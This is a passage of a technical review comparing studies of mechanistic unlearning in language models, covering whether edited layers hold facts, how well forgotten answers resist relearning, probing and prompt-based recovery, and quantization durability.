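*Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that controls which edited the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers or random components were "competitive" with the hand-picked layers on relearning. If random components resist relearning nearly as well, resistance can't be evidence that the edited layers perform the lookup. The 63 percent figure shows that causal tracing selected unusually bad weights for this purpose. The paper's summary for general readers calls the edited model "far more resistant" to recovery, which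 is fair relative to causal tracing but not to these controls.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that the amount a model relearns is hard to compare between methods that started from different levels of forgetting, so it compares models with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material. This problem is smaller for the athlete edits than for the basketball table, because all the athlete edits did about equally well on the original prompt before retraining.

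### Reading the old answer from the edited model

The team also trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After edits placed by the output-tracing methods, the probes could still recover the original sport from some early layers with almost 100 percent accuracy. After edits to the hand-picked layers, the original sport was less detectable and the new one was detectable in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the whole-model, all-MLP and random-MLP controls were competitive on this test too.

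Part of this result follows from where the edits were. Training a layer can't change the vectors in earlier layers, so if a method selects only components after layer 15, a probe at layer 8 must give the same output as before. The probes confirm that the sport can still be decoded at the athlete's name after late edits, but they don't independently confirm that the lookup happens in layers 2 to 8, because those layers were chosen using probes.

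A search for prompts that bring the old answers back gave similar results. The team optimized extra input vectors at the end of the prompt on half of the facts and tested them on the other half. These vectors mostly failed to restore the old answers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, they restored more than 60 percent of the original sports after output-tracing edits, but less than 40 percent after edits to the hand-picked layers, all MLP layers or the whole model.

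### Lookup layers or just early layers

For the athletes, the hand-picked layers are a continuous block near the start of each model. None of the controls trained a different early block chosen without analysis. The random MLP layers are scattered through the model, and the other controls include late layers. The advantage on multiple choice could therefore come from the lookup or from something that many early layers share.

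Early edits would plausibly generalize in any case, because a multiple-choice question and an ordinary sentence both contain the athlete's name, and the early layers process it in much the same way. The two formats differ in how the model has to present the answer, which later layers handle. An early edit changes information that every format uses, whereas a late edit may change only the processing for one format. The team gives nearly this explanation for its results, but it requires only that the edit come before the processing for the two formats diverges.

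A rule such as "train the MLP layers in the first quarter of the model" would select almost the same weights in Gemma-7B as the probes did. If that rule worked equally well, the hand analysis would have added little for this purpose. There would be direct evidence for choosing layers 2 to 7 if training them clearly worked better than training a neighbouring block of the same size.

### Unlearning when the location is known

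In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that unlearning depends on location. Using questions about fictitious authors, they compared three automated ways of choosing 10 percent of the value vectors (the rows of an MLP layer's second matrix) with a random 10 percent. The random choice gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retention in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct.

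Automated methods may be bad at finding the right vectors, so Lee and colleagues then created a case where the right vectors were known. They first trained a model on the facts it should keep, updating all its parameters. Then they taught it the facts it would later have to forget, updating only a random 10 percent of the value vectors. Finally, they made it unlearn those facts by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

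The table gives the area under the curve of retention against forgetting during unlearning. Higher is better. WGA lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, NPO and DPO use them as examples of answers to avoid, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of them.

| Objective | Llama, right vectors | Llama, wrong vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, wrong vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
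| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the location made no detectable difference (every p-value was above 0.3, with five random seeds per condition). Lee and colleagues also trained the wrong vectors to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the facts. This worked about as well as training the right ones. They conclude that a model can forget the same fact through changes in many different places.

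This weakens any argument that successful unlearning shows where a fact was stored. But it doesn't refute the result for the hand-picked layers, because both sets of vectors were scattered at random across the model. The "wrong" set so included vectors in the same layers as the right one, and the experiment didn't compare early layers with late ones. The main experiments also left out the relearning test, where the gap between the hand-picked layers and causal tracing was largest.

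*LACUNA* reaches a more favourable conclusion about location. The researchers planted invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details in its two OLMo models, then measured how well each unlearning method's changes distinguished the weights that held these facts from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no distinction. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the unwanted answers well. A method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

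They then retrained the models on other people's details and tried up to 200 times to extract each forgotten item. The method with the known weights leaked least for email addresses, but one existing method was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Lee and colleagues kept the training objective the same and changed only the location, which isolates the effect of location on forgetting and retention. *LACUNA* changes both, because the method given the known weights uses a simpler objective than its closest rival. But it also tries to bring the information back, and location might matter only then. Neither study places the facts in a hand-picked range of layers, and both plant them through special training that may not resemble how a model normally learns.

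### Automated choices in later studies

Output-based methods don't always select late layers. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) applied causal mediation, a family of methods that includes causal tracing, to OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The method identified layers 0 to 5, and they confined their unlearning to those layers. This automated choice was nearly the same kind as the one from the hand analysis of Gemma and Llama.

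*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found a similar early peak for MLP layers at the subject's last token, but editing those layers seriously damaged the models' general abilities. For Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, it therefore edited middle layers, where the effects at the prompt's last token were largest. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reported no such damage from training early layers in Llama-3-8B. The two papers update the layers differently, so the best layers to edit may depend on the update method as well as on where the lookup happens.

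Gradient-based attribution has continued to favour later layers. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The ten highest-ranked MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B (numbered 0 to 31) were 30, 14, 31, 19, 29, 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17. None is among layers 2 to 8, the range the probes had indicated for Llama-3-8B. The questions are also quite different from "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", so both sets of layers could be right for their own tasks.

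The edits Sadhu and colleagues made in these late layers passed a different test of durability: they survived rounding the model's weights to four bits each. Companies often do this to save memory, but it can erase the small changes made by unlearning and bring the forgotten answers back. The result is only weak evidence for the choice of layers, because the method enlarges every change that would otherwise be too small to survive. Sadhu and colleagues calculated that concentrating the edit in ten layers would not have been enough without this step.

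To test the choice itself, they compared it with a random set of the same size at the same level of forgetting. Their measure is

CAD = Σ |s(e) − s′(e)| / Σ |s(e)|

where s(e) and s′(e) are the attribution scores of connection e before and after unlearning, and the sums run over the connections in the original circuit. A value near 0 means that the circuit is intact. Training the selected layers gave 1.143, and training the random set gave 0.743. But the same attribution method chose the circuit and measured the damage to it, so an edit inside the circuit has an advantage from the start. This is the automated counterpart of the overlap table, in which the hand analysis supplied both one of the contestants and the standard.

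### Forgetting a fact and reading it

Even a perfect unlearning experiment would test only one meaning of localization, which is whether training the selected components makes the model forget a fact. An automated method can correctly identify the heads that extract Jordan's sport, because removing them changes the answer. Training those heads is still a poor way to make the model forget the sport, because it remains in the vector at "Jordan", where the model can use it to answer another prompt. The multiple-choice score of 0.767 for attribution patching therefore doesn't mean that the components it selected were unimportant for completing the sentence.

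The opposite error is also possible, because an edit can make a fact hard to recover without changing the place where the model stored it. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, testing whether performance on the forgotten material changes smoothly along a straight line between the two sets of weights. For most methods it didn't, even when the two models were otherwise about equally useful. Only NPO produced a model that seemed mechanistically similar to the retrained one, so most of the other methods probably reached an acceptable result by a different mechanism.

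Results can also depend on which facts researchers choose. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues note that the same procedure reliably erases some items and leaves others in place, and they link the difference to the circuits behind each item. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, every method edited the same fixed sets of 16 or 64 athletes or facts. This makes the comparison fair, but a different set could change the size of the gaps between methods.

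*Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, separates the two questions. It uses causal tracing to find layers involved in recognizing a person, then further tests, including transplanting weights, to find which of those layers hold something that an edit can remove. Its researchers report that the MLP layers identified this way matter for making a model forget one person without harming the rest. An equivalent result for the athletes would show that transplanting layers 2 to 8 from an edited Llama-3-8B into the original model transfers the new sports, and that transplanting another block of the same size doesn't.
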